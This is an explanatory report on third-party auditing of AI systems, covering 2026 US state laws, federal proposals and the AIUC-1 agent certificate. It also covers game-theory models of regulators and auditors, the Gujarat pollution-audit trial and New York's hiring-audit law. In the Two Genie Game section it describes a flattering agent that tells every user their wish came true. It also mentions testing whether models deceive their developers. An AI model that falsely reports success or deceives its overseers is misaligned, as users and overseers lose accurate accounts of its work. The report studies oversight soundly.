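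The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, omits the commission and the two sets of standards. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider an applicant's methods, technical staff and independence. It must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or lets its cybersecurity lapse. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

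An audit is now relevant evidence in court of how careful a company was, but it is not conclusive. This is fairer to an injured person than the original presumption, because a certificate may rest on tests that never covered the kind of accident that occurred. It also gives companies less reason to pay for an assessment. Those that still do will probably expect to pass or have customers who insist on one.

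An IVO could assess Ana's agent for wrong orders or bias towards particular sellers, since the law covers AI systems of any size and level of autonomy. The committee's analysis cites a precedent from the 1980s, when an audit of American Airlines' booking program found that it listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. But an IVO would assess the agent only if the household-services company commissioned it, and the law would not make the company publish the result. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding, but they do not have to report which systems failed.

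AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a firm that tests an agent only for accuracy could stay off the register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's overview, describes the rule too broadly, as a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

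To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a short description of its services and an account of its procedures. The law does not require an examination. Most oversight happens after registration. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct.

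The independence rules bar auditors from evaluating their own work and from negotiating for a job with a client while auditing it. A person who held a relevant post at the client in the previous 12 months cannot join the audit. An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

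Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client. The report must state what the auditor could not examine and any important gaps in evidence or access, which would help a reader judge a clean result. But the law does not entitle the public or the state to a copy, so outsiders will see these caveats only if the company shares them or another law requires disclosure.

### Virginia's study and a federal draft

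Virginia considered going further than a register with HB 797, which originally would have created a state licence for IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature ordered a study instead. The act, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), gave a legislative commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether such a framework was feasible, whether anyone could measure the risks, and what it would cost. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to consider a licence and which agency could run it. The budget for the work was $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

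The act does not specify who would pay an IVO, what access it would have or who would read its reports. It covers assessments of AI models and applications against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage, so a future licence could cover assessments of agents that cause either. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

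A proposal in Congress resembles Hadfield and Clark's more closely. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", that would require large developers to hire IVOs that the federal government licenses and supervises. The government could revoke an IVO's licence. No state has yet combined compulsory audits with revocable licences for auditors.

### The White House Accord

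Companies made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

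The companies are therefore hiring auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how a company works and collect its records, but cannot yet tell whether its controls meet the minimum. Companies and auditors may also settle the scope of their contracts first and then resist standards that would require more work. But the Accord will put auditors inside these companies a year before Illinois requires it, and the experience could show which kinds of access auditors need.

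The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one pays no fine under the Accord. It does risk bad publicity and the government's displeasure, which may matter a good deal to a firm that sells to federal agencies. The January standards will determine whether auditors look at agents at all. If they cover only model security and staff duties, an auditor could approve a company without watching any of its agents carry out a task.

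### AIUC-1: a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a standard that deals directly with AI agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that combines standards for agents with insurance against their failures. The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A company that wants the certificate has an outside auditor review its agent's safeguards. The agent also undergoes technical tests of how it responds to difficult or hostile instructions.

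AIUC designed the standard to complement SOC 2, in which a licensed accountant examines a service company's security controls but not how its agents behave. A business customer can read both reports to learn about security and agent behavior, and the agent's maker avoids paying two auditors to examine the same security controls.

To keep the certificate, a company must have its agent retested at least every three months. Agents change often, and a harmful change made at a random time would run for about six weeks on average before the next quarterly test, compared with six months before a yearly test. If an update caused 200 extra wrong orders a month, customers would receive an average of about 300 of them before a quarterly test and about 1,200 before a yearly one.

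That advantage exists only if the test would catch the fault. A test with invented customers could easily miss a fault that, like Ana's, depends on a user's own order history.

The company seeking the certificate chooses to take part and pays for the work, so AIUC-1 has the same conflict of interest as the state arrangements. Insurance could partly offset this conflict, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a reason to want strict tests, at least for the kinds of loss it covers. The insurer has less reason to care about harm to outsiders who are unlikely to claim.

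### Who is qualified to audit?

Audit firms themselves complain that the Accord does not define a qualified assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole". *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary tagged with the names of Patrick Sullivan and the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar case and adds that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

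Both firms have a commercial interest in the answer. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule limiting the work to accredited firms would remove some of its competitors. The argument about undercutting is still sound. A client that wants only a signature will choose the cheapest auditor who will give one, and outsiders cannot easily tell that signature from one backed by months of work.

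A strict qualification also has drawbacks. People who know how to test whether a model is deceiving its developer are often researchers, not accountants, so a rule based on accountancy could exclude non-profit groups such as METR, which has assessed Anthropic's models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a qualification could also certify skill in outdated methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc, which makes it hard to know what an examination for auditors should contain.

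Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by working with specialists, and a research group could qualify if it can also carry out a proper audit. But no official is charged with approving auditors beforehand, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and few such standards exist for AI models. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for AI risk is the voluntary one that NIST released in 2023.

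### Would better auditors be enough?

Competent auditors can still be given the wrong job. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, includes state laws, federal bills, executive action and industry plans in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn that a badly built assessment system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

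SB 315 is open to the second criticism because its audits cover only catastrophic risks. The reply is that states had to start somewhere, and that auditing every shopping agent each year would cost far more than auditing a few very large developers. The original SB 813 was open to the third criticism because its presumption would have helped developers in court if they held a certificate they had paid for. Its defenders could answer that few companies would volunteer without some legal benefit. The number of companies that volunteer under the law as passed will help show whether that is true.

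Bogen, who previously worked on responsible AI at Meta, also wants audits that can change what a company does, and argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe. None of the 2026 arrangements lets an auditor order a change. The Illinois auditor makes recommendations, and an auditor under AB 1405 describes, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. The company decides whether to adopt them. Giving the auditor a veto would make its advice harder to ignore, but it would also give a private firm paid by the company a power that normally belongs to a public authority.

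According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. The paper proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and provide funding, which would make evaluators less dependent on the goodwill of the developers they examine. The clearinghouse would itself need steady funding and would have to resist pressure from its funders.

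### Evaluators without a licence

Anthropic has argued for compulsory outside evaluation while opposing some of the controls that its critics want. A framework it published in June 2026, quoted in the committee analysis of SB 813, would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would have access to the full risk report and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review that included whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. It could not disclose confidential information, but would otherwise be largely free to criticise the developer.

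These terms are better than the Illinois ones because they specify access to models as well as documents, and because the evaluator publishes its own review. In Illinois, the developer edits the auditor's report before publishing it. But Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

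The case against licensing evaluators is that a scheme takes time to set up and could leave too few evaluators in a young field. Companies or politicians could also gain influence over the licensing office. If evaluators publish their reasoning, other experts can judge their work without a licence. These arguments have some merit, but publication exposes poor work only if somebody with enough information reads it, and the most important evidence is often confidential. Without a licence, the government also has nothing to withdraw from an evaluator that repeatedly misses serious problems.

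The rule on blocking models is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should regulate AI models somewhat as it regulates aircraft, and should block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. An aircraft maker has to show that its plane is safe before passengers board. Under the leaked draft, however, the government could block a model only by showing that it posed an imminent danger, and an evaluator's doubts would rarely be enough to show that.

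### State rules and a national rule

The leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic told critics that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The software industry objects more broadly to rules that differ from state to state. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813, according to the committee analysis. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country, so with separate state audits it could have to pay several firms to examine the same controls against slightly different criteria.

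State officials answer that Congress has left them little choice. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that states had to act because the federal government was "unwilling to step in", as StateScoop reports, and McNerney made the same point. Newsom also called for strong national rules, so the two sides share some ground, but they differ on whether states should wait for Congress.

The laws reduce the duplication. California's agency must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards and accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires the federal rules to include independent audits.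 The White House Accord would probably not qualify in its present form, because its audits are voluntary. A federal law with compulsory audits could qualify, and a developer could then undergo the national audit instead of the Illinois one.

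## Game-theory models of regulators, auditors, developers and users

An auditor that a developer picks and pays has an incentive to be lenient with that developer. Whether it is lenient depends on what else it stands to gain or lose, and on how developers and users respond. Since 2023, research teams with overlapping membership have studied these incentives using evolutionary game theory.

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the evolutionary version, nobody has to work out the best move. Each population contains many players, and each player follows a strategy, such as enforcing the rules or cutting corners. Now and then a player looks at another member of the same population and may copy that player's strategy. Strategies that pay well therefore spread. A common rule for copying is

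chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gain)),

where β measures how strongly players respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they copy half the time regardless of payoff. At β = 0.1, the value in most of this work, a player who would gain 4 by switching does so about 60% of the time. Players also try a strategy at random occasionally, so one that has died out can return.

### The game with three populations

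*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic game, in which each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator. The user chooses whether to trust and use the AI system, the developer chooses whether to pay for safety, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules or save the cost of enforcement. The regulator can be a private audit firm or a public body, and the model assumes that both pursue their own income.

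| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| bᵤ | User's benefit from safe AI | 4 |
| ε | Fraction of that benefit left if the AI is unsafe; a negative value means harm | −0.1 |
| bₚ | Developer's income when a user adopts its system | 4 |
| cₚ | Developer's extra cost of making the system safe | 0.5 |
| u | Penalty for an unsafe developer under an enforcing regulator | 1.5 |
| bᵣ | Regulator's income when a user adopts the system | 4 |
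| cᵣ | Regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 |
| v | Regulator's cost of punishing an unsafe developer | 0.5 |

The regulator earns money only when people use AI, as it would if a tax on AI sales funded it. The full payoffs are:

| User | Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts | Safe | Enforces | bᵤ | bₚ − cₚ | bᵣ − cᵣ |
| Trusts | Safe | Lax | bᵤ | bₚ − cₚ | bᵣ |
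| Trusts | Unsafe | Enforces | εbᵤ | bₚ − u | bᵣ − cᵣ − v |
| Trusts | Unsafe | Lax | εbᵤ | bₚ | bᵣ |
| Does not | Safe | Enforces | 0 | −cₚ | −cᵣ |
| Does not | Safe | Lax | 0 | −cₚ | 0 |
| Does not | Unsafe | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −cᵣ |
| Does not | Unsafe | Lax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find which way each population moves, compare the average payoffs of its two strategies. Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who are safe, and z the share of regulators who enforce. Then:

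- a user's gain from trusting is bᵤ × [y + ε(1 − y)]
- a developer's gain from being safe is u × x × z − cₚ
- a regulator's gain from enforcing is −cᵣ − v × x × (1 − y).

The regulator's gain from enforcing is negative whatever the other players do, because it collects the same income from adoption either way and enforcing adds costs. Raising the developer's penalty, u, does not change this, because u is not part of the regulator's gain.

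Suppose, with the example values, that all regulators enforce the rules, all developers are safe and all users use AI. Each regulator earns 3.5 but would earn 4 by being lax, so regulators stop enforcing. Without enforcement, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 4, so developers stop being safe. As they do, a user's payoff falls from 4 to −0.4. Users start to leave when fewer than one developer in eleven is safe, and eventually nobody uses AI and everyone earns zero. If unsafe AI were still slightly useful (ε = 0.2, say), users would keep using it.

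### Rewards for regulators

Alalawi and colleagues propose two solutions. In the first, the government pays regulators a reward, w, for each unsafe developer they catch. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes (w − v) × x × (1 − y) − cᵣ. If w is 2 and all users trust, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. The two populations therefore cycle. Enforcement makes developers safe, which leaves too few unsafe developers to make enforcing worthwhile, so regulators stop enforcing and developers become unsafe again.

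This route works only for fairly harmless AI. In the paper's populations of 100, trust did not develop when unsafe AI harmed users. The paper also calls a state with trusting users, safe developers and no enforcement stable. This contradicts its own payoffs, under which any developer in that state could save 0.5 by dropping safety.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) had already found a worse problem with paying regulators for catching unsafe companies in *Both eyes open*, which models a regulatory market of the kind Hadfield and Clark propose. In the model, a diligent regulator spends 1 unit more than a lazy one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lazy one catches none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how to behave.

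The government can pay a "bounty" of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. Or it can pay a "vigilant" incentive, which gives every regulator 1.2 in any case but takes the money back if the regulator missed an unsafe company. The regulators' payoffs are:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: diligent | Bounty: lazy | Vigilant: diligent | Vigilant: lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a diligent regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
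| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The first row matters most, because companies that can see a regulator's effort will adapt to it. A diligent regulator deters its clients from unsafe behavior, so it earns nothing under a bounty. It earns 0.2 under the vigilant incentive, while a lazy regulator loses its payment. The payment has to exceed 1, the extra cost of diligence.

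The vigilant incentive also has a weakness when companies become safe out of habit. Lazy regulators then earn more than diligent ones, and standards can slip until companies notice. Bova and colleagues also warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives the best ratings to the regulators that report the most violations.

None of the American arrangements of 2026 uses a vigilant incentive. Illinois forbids audit fees that depend on the findings, which prevents developers from offering bounties but does not penalise auditors for missing faults. California can remove an assessor for misrepresenting its work, but overlooking a dangerous system is not among the grounds listed in the law. A vigilant incentive would also require the government to discover what the auditor missed, which is again easier for wrong orders than for rare disasters.

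### Users who trust only effective regulators

The second way out relies on users. Each regulator has a public reputation, and users adopt an AI system only if its regulator enforces the rules. This conditional trust changes what a lax regulator earns. With safe developers, the regulator's payoffs are:

| Users and cost of enforcement | Enforces | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| Users trust regardless; enforcement costs 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
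| Users trust only effective regulators; enforcement costs 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Users trust only effective regulators; enforcement costs 5 | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, a lax regulator loses all its income, so regulators earn more by enforcing the rules, developers comply and users trust. Alalawi and colleagues found that cheap enforcement and conditional trust together led to this outcome whether or not regulators were rewarded for catching violations, even when unsafe AI harmed its users.

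Trust collapses in the third row, where enforcement costs more than the regulator can earn from adoption. Regulators become lax, users leave, and a safe developer loses 0.5 on a product that nobody buys. Rewarding regulators more than 1.5 for each unsafe developer they catch would make enforcement worthwhile again, but only while some developers were unsafe, so the cycle would return. Discerning users can even be worse off than careless ones. If unsafe AI is still worth 0.8 to a user, the careless user gets 0.8 and the discerning one gets nothing.

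The cost of 5 is invented, but the problem may be real. Alalawi and colleagues point out that testing the most advanced models takes expensive hardware and specialists whom developers also want to hire. They suggest that governments build up their own testing capacity or subsidise promising evaluators.

The game also leaves out the many people who use AI without looking at the regulator's record, because its users either trust conditionally or never trust. If a share q of users trusts conditionally and the rest use AI regardless, a lax regulator loses only 4 × q. Enforcement at a cost of 0.5 is then worthwhile for the regulator if more than one user in eight trusts conditionally. At a cost of 3, the share must be more than three in four.

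Discerning users may also become rarer, because once every regulator enforces, careless users do just as well, and better if looking up the record takes any effort.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modelled users who lose some payoff each time they check whether a developer's system is safe. They define trust as checking less often, and criticise earlier models for equating it with adoption. In their game, a user deals with the same developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt, some never do, and some check every round and leave if the system is unsafe. Others check until they have seen three safe rounds, then check only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, this last group checks 4.75 times on average, compared with ten times for users who check every round.

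Users who check whether developers are safe give them a strong incentive to be so. With a safety cost of 0.5 and a fine of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 0.39 per round from a user who checks and then leaves, while a safe one earns 3.5. In the simulation, all developers became safe when checks cost little, even though the fine was small. When each check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and users then stopped using AI.

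Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulation alone is not enough, although in some of their calculations a fine well above the cost of safety led to safe AI and near-universal use even when checking was expensive. However, the fine in this model is automatic. No regulator has to decide whether to impose it, so the problem that Alalawi and colleagues identified cannot arise. Developers in the model also choose between safe and unsafe only once, at the start. A real developer could behave well for three rounds and then release a worse update, which is the main danger for a user who has stopped checking.

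### Journalists as a source of information

Conditional trust requires someone to tell users which regulators are effective. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added a fourth population of journalists and other commentators, who also look after their own interests. A commentator can pay to investigate and so give correct advice, or guess. Correct advice earns a reputational gain, and wrong advice brings a loss. Investigating pays if

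share of users who follow the advice × chance that a guess is wrong × (gain + loss) > cost of investigating.

Suppose that all users follow the advice, half of all guesses are wrong, and the loss from being wrong is 1. If an investigation costs 0.5, any positive gain from being right makes it worthwhile. If it costs 5, the gain has to exceed 9. In the model, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe AI spread when the reward for being right and the damage from being wrong were both small.

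The results also depend on whom the commentators investigate. When they reported accurately on developers, users avoided unsafe products, so developers acted safely without any enforcement. Regulators then stopped enforcing, since they earned their income anyway. Accurate reports about regulators produced the same results as conditional trust, including its failure when enforcement was too expensive and unsafe AI was still slightly useful.

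For Ana's shopping agent, the first kind of report is more practical. A consumer magazine could place 200 test orders and count the mistakes without having to judge an audit firm. But if regulators check less because journalists are checking, harms that journalists cannot easily test for may go unnoticed.

The same payoffs show how accurate the information about regulators has to be. With safe developers and users who follow the advice, enforcement pays if

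4 × (1 − 2 × error rate) > cost of enforcement.

The advice can be wrong almost 44% of the time if enforcement costs 0.5, but at most 12.5% of the time if it costs 3. If the advice is wrong half the time, regulators have no reason to enforce, whatever enforcement costs.

### Language models in the players' roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the three roles, describing the game and its payoffs in a prompt and asking each model to choose. In each game, the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played all three roles.

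| Version of the game | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| One round, trust not conditional | Users mostly refused to trust | Trust, safety and enforcement were common even when enforcement was expensive |
| One round, conditional trust | More trust and more compliance | No trust, unsafe developers, lax regulators |
| Ten rounds | Developers and regulators started well and got worse; users trusted little | Cooperation dipped, then recovered |

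Buscemi and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Mistral as more "pessimistic" than game theory predicts, but the two differed in the single-round game, where conditional trust raised trust with GPT-4o and destroyed it with Mistral. The description better fits the games in which the researchers gave one player a personality, such as "risk-averse" or "strict". Both models then mostly ended up with no trust, no safety and no enforcement, in settings where the original game-theory model predicts full trust.

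Balabanova and colleagues ran their media game with the same two models. The regulators were almost always lax when commentators investigated developers, as the theory predicts. They were also mostly lax when commentators investigated regulators, which the theory does not predict.

These results are weak evidence about people. Two models, both old by the standards of late 2026, gave opposite answers to the same payoff table, so their choices probably reflect how their makers trained them more than how users or regulators behave. The disagreement matters to any organisation that might use language models to draft or test regulatory policy, because its conclusions could depend on which model it chose.

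### The Two Genie Game

A company can also build the audit into the agent. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) asks whether an agent that audits itself can win users from a more flattering rival. One genie assures every villager that their wish has come true. The other scores each possible response for harm and may modify or refuse the wish. Villagers at first find the second genie slow and unhelpful, but they learn of the first genie's failures by talking to each other.

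The careful agent therefore becomes more attractive as more users learn how the two agents actually behave. On a scale where the flattering agent's exaggeration counts as 1, and with the paper's central settings, the careful agent's attractiveness is 0.4 lower than the flattering agent's when no users know and 0.7 higher when all do. If users learn about both agents at the same pace, the two are equally attractive when about 36% of users know.

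Adoption also has a tipping point. The careful agent almost certainly takes over above it, but users drift back to the flattering agent below it. The community must reach that point before running out of a limited resource, such as money or patience. Lewis-Sandy checked the core algebra with Lean, a proof-checking language, so the reasoning is reliable if the assumptions hold.

An agent can win the market and still harm the community, because its audit may weight harms differently from how the community would. A shopping agent's audit might score price and honesty but give no weight to the cost of returned goods. Users would be pleased and the audit results would be good, but shops would lose money. In the model, a harmful agent can take over only if it is much more useful to its users than the rival, by about 0.8 on the same scale. Once it has taken over, users have no rival to compare it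 with, and nothing in the model corrects the mistake.

An outside auditor might correct it by measuring the harms that the agent's own audit leaves out. The model contains no such auditor, so its results have little bearing on third-party certificates such as AIUC-1. But they are a reason not to treat a certified agent's popularity as proof that certification works.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

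Conditional trust depends on users being able to see how hard a regulator works. Under the laws and schemes of 2026, they would mostly see a redacted report or a certificate. If careful and careless auditors issue the same certificate, conditional trust gives auditors no reason to be careful. Alalawi and colleagues suggest creating a public register that links each evaluation to a particular model, and having evaluators publish their test plans in advance. Both measures would help experts and large business customers more than someone like Ana, who is unlikely to read a test plan before buying filters.

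The models also differ in who the regulator is. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), which applies a similar game to false information from AI, models the regulator as a government body. Bova and colleagues model it as licensed private firms, which they compare with a government inspector assumed to be always diligent. That inspector removed all unsafe behaviour where society would want companies to be safe, but also slowed companies down where the risks were small. The comparison depends on that assumption, because in the game by Alalawi and colleagues, a public body with the same pay as a private auditor would cut the same corners.

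Neither assumption seems to fit both public regulators and private auditors. Officials have legal duties and usually a fixed budget, so their income does not fall when Ana stops using her agent, though they may still be overworked or under political pressure. Under the Illinois law, the developer pays the private auditor, so the auditor's income depends on keeping a client rather than on winning users' trust. Conditional trust would influence that auditor only indirectly, if developers found that hiring an auditor known to be strict attracted customers. For private audits, the model's central mechanism therefore has an extra step that no player in the game represents.

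The original game defines trust as use, so it cannot represent reluctant use or partial trust such as Ana's $50 rule. Bashir and colleagues count how often users check, which comes closer to measuring what this field calls reliance. But users may also check rarely because checking is difficult, so this measure does not show what they believe.

None of these games includes platform operators. An operator that already logs every step of an agent's work could probably detect some faults at a much lower cost than an outside auditor. Sharing those logs would reduce the model's cost of enforcement, which determines whether conditional trust survives. The games also omit sudden events that change many minds at once. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives among the field's open questions.

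### Predictions that experiments and surveys could test

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Users avoid an agent if they learn that its regulator is lax | Users rely on the agent equally under real and empty oversight |
| Users check less after a run of good results, and when checking costs more | Users check equally often in each case |
| Accurate reports about an agent's failures drive users away | Users read the reports and carry on as before |
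| Inspectors who earn money only from catches lose interest once companies behave | Their effort stays the same |

A test of the first prediction should measure the size of the effect as well as whether it exists. With the example values, regulators keep enforcing if slightly more than one user in eight responds to the quality of oversight, so the mechanism could work even if an experiment found that most people ignore that quality. The mechanism would fail if people responded to the mere presence of a badge, because auditors would then gain as much from issuing one with little scrutiny as from careful work. An experiment therefore needs at least three groups: one with no oversight, one with effective oversight and one with oversight that participants could discover to be ineffective.

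Surveys can show whether people know who audits the agents they use, and whether they say they would stop using an agent after a bad audit. If hardly anyone knows who the auditors are, conditional trust cannot be working yet, though it might work with better information.

Testing the prediction about inspectors requires evidence of how inspectors behave. Researchers could pay volunteers to play the role under each payment scheme, or compare real auditors' work before and after a change in who pays them.

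## How well private auditing has worked where it has been measured

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm. The factory chooses and pays the firm, as an AI developer will under the Illinois law. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these terms for about half of 473 factories over two years and left the others under the normal system.

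### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the normal system, the state's pollution board recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost around 40,000.

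Working with the board, the researchers made three changes in the first year and added a fourth in the second.

| Term | Normal system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Pay | The factory pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None that auditors know of | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
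| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings match the re-checks |

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked factories in the normal system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that 56% were, so about 29% of readings had been falsely reported as passing.

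The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where a factory could pass without drawing attention. The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings were between 112.5 and 150, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

Under the reformed system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still misreported their figures: 39% of their particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

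The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate by almost half. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. These factories also faced the greatest risk of punishment if auditors reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

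### How the trial isolates the cause

The factories that got the new terms were chosen at random, so any other differences between the two groups, such as in their managers' honesty, should have been due to chance. If factories had volunteered, the cleaner ones might have signed up and made the reform look better than it was.

When an auditor reports more pollution, either the factory has become dirtier or the auditor has become more truthful. The audit report alone can't show which, but a re-check can, by measuring pollution again at the same spot, typically ten days later.

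Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits when the factory was in the reformed group, so attracting honest firms cannot fully explain the reform's effect. Comparing these firms' reports directly with re-checks gives a result in the same direction, but a less precise one.

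The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the reformed factories got all the changes together. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other industries, cites the trial as evidence about who pays the auditor, which is only part of what it tested. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip measurements, and a well-paid auditor whose work nobody re-checked could pocket the extra money.

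There is some separate evidence for the accuracy reward, because reported pollution in the reformed group jumped when the reward began. But it began for every factory in that group at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. The reward avoids the flaw that game-theory models find in paying inspectors per violation, because an auditor earns as much for correctly reporting a clean factory as a polluting one.

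The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Hiring algorithms in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to AI agents because it concerns software, but nobody has tested it in an experiment. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the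 city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the audits of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit, because its managers give the score more weight. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the score. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers could count only the employers that complied, a problem they call "null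 compliance."

Employers had a reason not to publish their audits, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. Such a lawsuit could cost more than the city's fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year.

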